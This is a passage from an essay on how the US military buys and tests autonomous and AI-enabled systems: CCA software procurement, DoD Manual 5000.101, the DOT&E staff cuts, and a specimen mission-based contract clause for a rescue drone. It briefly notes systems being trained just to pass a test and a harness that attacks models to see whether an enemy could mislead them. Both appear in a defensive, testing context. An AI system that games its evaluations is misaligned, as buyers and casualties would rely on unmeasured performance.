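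Buying autonomy software separately from the vehicle divides control further. The US Air Force is doing this for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. It chose General Atomics and Anduril to build the first aircraft and bought mission software from other companies, including Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. A government-owned standard defines how software and aircraft connect, so the Air Force can replace one without replacing the other.

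This arrangement lets the Air Force avoid depending on one supplier and improve the software without waiting for a new jet. But if an aircraft turns late and loses its target, the software company can blame the flight controls, and the aircraft builder can blame the software. Both products may have passed their own acceptance tests, and the interface standard covers only the situations its writers anticipated. The Air Force has in effect become the integrator, so it has to run the mission-level tests itself and pay to fix most of the problems they reveal.

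Timing also discourages these tests. A full-mission test needs a nearly finished system, so it comes when changes are expensive and the next production decision is close. DOT&E acknowledges that operational testing can reveal a problem that delays delivery or, at worst, a fatal flaw. A programme manager who has promised a delivery date has little reason to add a contract requirement that could delay it. Gilmore replies that tests cost a small fraction of a programme's budget, and that developmental testing should have found many of the problems they reveal.

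Fast purchasing routes can reduce testing further. One such route, the "middle tier of acquisition", is for prototypes and equipment that the armed forces want within about five years. In February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quotes GAO's concern that the armed services were "potentially using" this and similar routes to avoid operational tests, though this has not been proven. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the middle tier lies outside DOT&E's formal mandate.

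A programme can move quickly without cutting tests. In December 2025, GAO recommended involving testers when a programme first plans its purchases, testing in repeated small rounds and asking users for feedback throughout. The department accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Warren and her colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the department had not yet addressed any of the recommendations.

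### What DoD Manual 5000.101 adds

DoD Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets the Department of Defense's rules for operational tests of AI-enabled systems and gives more weight to the whole system than to the model. Evaluators "may" test a model on its own, but they "must" evaluate how it interacts with the system's other parts, its users and the system as a whole. They must also consider the consequences of the model's errors, which a plain accuracy score doesn't measure.

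The manual also makes it harder for developers to train a system just to pass the test. Developers and testers share one set of test data so that they measure the same thing. Testers also keep an independent set that developers never see and that has no examples in common with the developers' data. The independent set has to represent real operations and include unfamiliar examples, and it should allow for erroneous inputs. For the medical aircraft, it might include photographs from a valley where the developers have never flown.

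Under Section 4.1.c, the test organizations should work with the programme manager on contract terms. The section's examples all concern access to the developer's computing environment, training data, models, training methods, safety documents, software emulations and interface descriptions. These rights are valuable, but the section doesn't mention acceptance tests or payment, so a contract could grant all this access and still base the supplier's payment on a detector score.

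The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and generative AI until methods for testing them mature. Researchers often use reinforcement learning to train software for air combat, so the exclusion could matter for aircraft like the Air Force's uncrewed jets.

It is unclear how closely programmes still follow the manual. The 2025 memo that cut DOT&E's staff didn't cancel the manual, but it ordered the office to stop any work the law doesn't require, without listing that work.

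### Cuts at the operational-test office

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed that memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), on 27 May 2025. It limited DOT&E to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within a week. Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

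The size of the cut depends on the baseline. GAO counted 126 authorized civilian posts before the change, which makes the civilian reduction 76%. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that 94 people worked in the office, including military staff, which makes the overall reduction about half.

The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 to 173. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. The contractors who left included the Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed the department's test data and employed Lambrecht and Simpson. DOT&E staff told GAO that they could not access the institute's central data for about two months.

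Warren and other Democrats in Congress want Hegseth to reverse the cuts. They quote GAO's warning of a greater risk that troops will receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Faults in a weapon that nobody has tested wouldn't yet be on record. The department has not published an analysis to support the savings, and by May 2026 it had missed a deadline to report to Congress on how the changes affected testing.

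Outsiders can also see less than before. On 30 July 2026 the department removed 25 years of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from public view. The department argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). That danger is plausible, but the reports were also the public's main source on whether weapons work. A policy analyst quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) argues that Congress now has much less information for its decisions. POGO (2026), a watchdog group, keeps a public archive of the reports.

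With fewer independent testers after the purchase, the tests written into the contract matter more.

### Attempts to buy on mission results

Some buyers let suppliers compete on a mission and pay the winners. XPRIZE's wildfire final did this with prize money instead of a contract. In February 2026, the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program invited 25 companies to bring small attack drones to Fort Benning in Georgia, where military operators flew them. The Pentagon planned to order about $150 million worth of drones after the trial.

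Competitions suit cheap drones because one company supplies nearly the whole system, the buyer can try dozens of designs before ordering any, and each company bears the cost of losing. A competition would be much harder with the P-8A, at an estimated $35 billion for 122 aircraft, or almost $290 million each. Competitions only rank the entrants, so the buyer still needs a minimum score in case they are all poor.

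The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, has tried to improve the tests. Defense News correspondent Michael Peck describes its call for a "harness", a common system for testing AI models from any supplier, with proposals due by 24 March 2026. The harness would run the same work with people alone, AI alone and both together, to see whether the team gets better mission results than either alone. It would also simulate stress and failing networks, and attack the models to see whether an enemy could mislead them.

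The comparison with people alone is especially useful because a model could score 95% on its own and still slow a team down, for example if an analyst has to check every answer. If a buyer finds that a team succeeds on 80% of tasks with the model and 82% without it, the model's own score is no reason to buy it. But the unit was asking for a test tool, and a buyer would still have to write the results into a contract.

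### A specimen clause for the medical aircraft

The rescue service could pair component thresholds with a mission-level test along these lines. "The Service" is the buyer and owns the dispatch software and radio link, and "the Contractor" supplies the aircraft and the kit.

1. On images that the Service has kept from the Contractor, the detector shall find at least 95% of people in each listed condition, including low sun and broken woodland. The aircraft shall drop the kit within 5 metres of the given point in at least 19 of 20 drops. When it has done both, the Service shall pay 60% of the price.
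2. The parties shall then check together that the casualty's location stays correct to within 10 metres at every handover, from the caller's phone to the aircraft.
3. The Service shall run 32 missions with its own dispatchers and crews and with untrained bystanders, under a plan that both parties signed with this contract. A mission succeeds if the bystander uses the right item within 15 minutes of the call, nobody is hurt, and the aircraft stays at least 10 metres from everyone. The aircraft passes if at least 27 missions succeed and nobody is hurt in any of them. The Service shall then pay another 30%.
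4. An independent panel shall use the logs to decide what caused each failure. Failures that it cannot explain count against the Contractor.
5. If the test fails, but the Contractor is responsible for no more than five failures and no injury, the Service shall still pay the 30%. It shall correct its own equipment and pay for another test. Otherwise, the Contractor shall correct the aircraft and pay for another test.
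6. The Service shall not send the aircraft to real casualties until it has passed.
7. The Contractor shall give the testers access to its models, data and logs. After any change to the software, it shall repeat the component tests, and the Service may fly up to eight more missions at the Contractor's expense.
8. The Service shall keep the last 10% for a year, to cover faults that appear in use.

Mission metrics and trial design matter as much here as in any other trial, but a contract also has to settle how often luck decides the payment. If missions fail independently and all have the same chance of success, the 27-out-of-32 rule works like this, leaving injuries aside:

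| Aircraft's true success rate in the test | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 95% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 70% | 5% |

A contractor whose aircraft succeeds 90% of the time therefore has about a 9% chance of failing the test through bad luck. If another test costs $200,000, that adds about $19,000 to the expected cost of the contract. For an aircraft that succeeds 80% of the time, the chance of failing is 64% and the expected cost is about $128,000. The clause is cheaper for a bidder with a good aircraft, which helps the service choose between bidders. But small companies may struggle to wait for 30% of the price, so the first payment should be large enough to keep them solvent.

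In the 32-mission trial imagined earlier, 26 missions succeeded, one fewer than required. The dispatch software caused five of the six failures, and the latch on the kit caused the other. Under this clause the contractor gets its 30%, because it was responsible only for the latch. The service has to fix its software and pay for another test before it can use the aircraft. The handover check in the second paragraph would probably have found the rounding beforehand, with a few phone calls. If the contract had only the first paragraph, the service would have paid the contractor in full and started using the aircraft with the fault.

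| Risk | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| A part misses its threshold | Contractor |
| Parts of the aircraft fail together, as in the loop of gusts and search turns | Contractor |
| Dispatch software, radio link or crew fails | Service |
| Nobody can explain a failure | Contractor, which designs the aircraft's recorders |
| A good aircraft fails by bad luck | Contractor |
| A poor aircraft passes by good luck | Service and casualties |
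| A rare fault appears after acceptance | Casualties first, then the Service, and the Contractor up to the last 10% |

Holding the contractor responsible for unexplained failures is harsh, but it gives the company a reason to build good recorders. If the contractor were not responsible for them, it would benefit from building an aircraft that kept no records. The independent panel also matters because each side saves money by blaming the other.

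The service could learn more from the same flights by recording how long each casualty waits, instead of only whether help came within 15 minutes. According to Gilmore's annual report, such continuous measures reduce the test size by half or more. They are a weaker basis for payment, because a dispute over a pass or a fail is easier to settle than one over a difference in average times. The service could pay according to the number of casualties reached within 15 minutes and use the waiting times to decide where to station its aircraft.

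A trial of 32 missions will probably miss a rare fault, and the casualties it would harm are not parties to the contract. The component thresholds give them some protection, because the service can test the detector on many thousands of images from conditions that did not occur in the trial. The money held back for a year gives the contractor a reason to fix faults that appear later, but only if the contract also requires the service to record and report every failed delivery.
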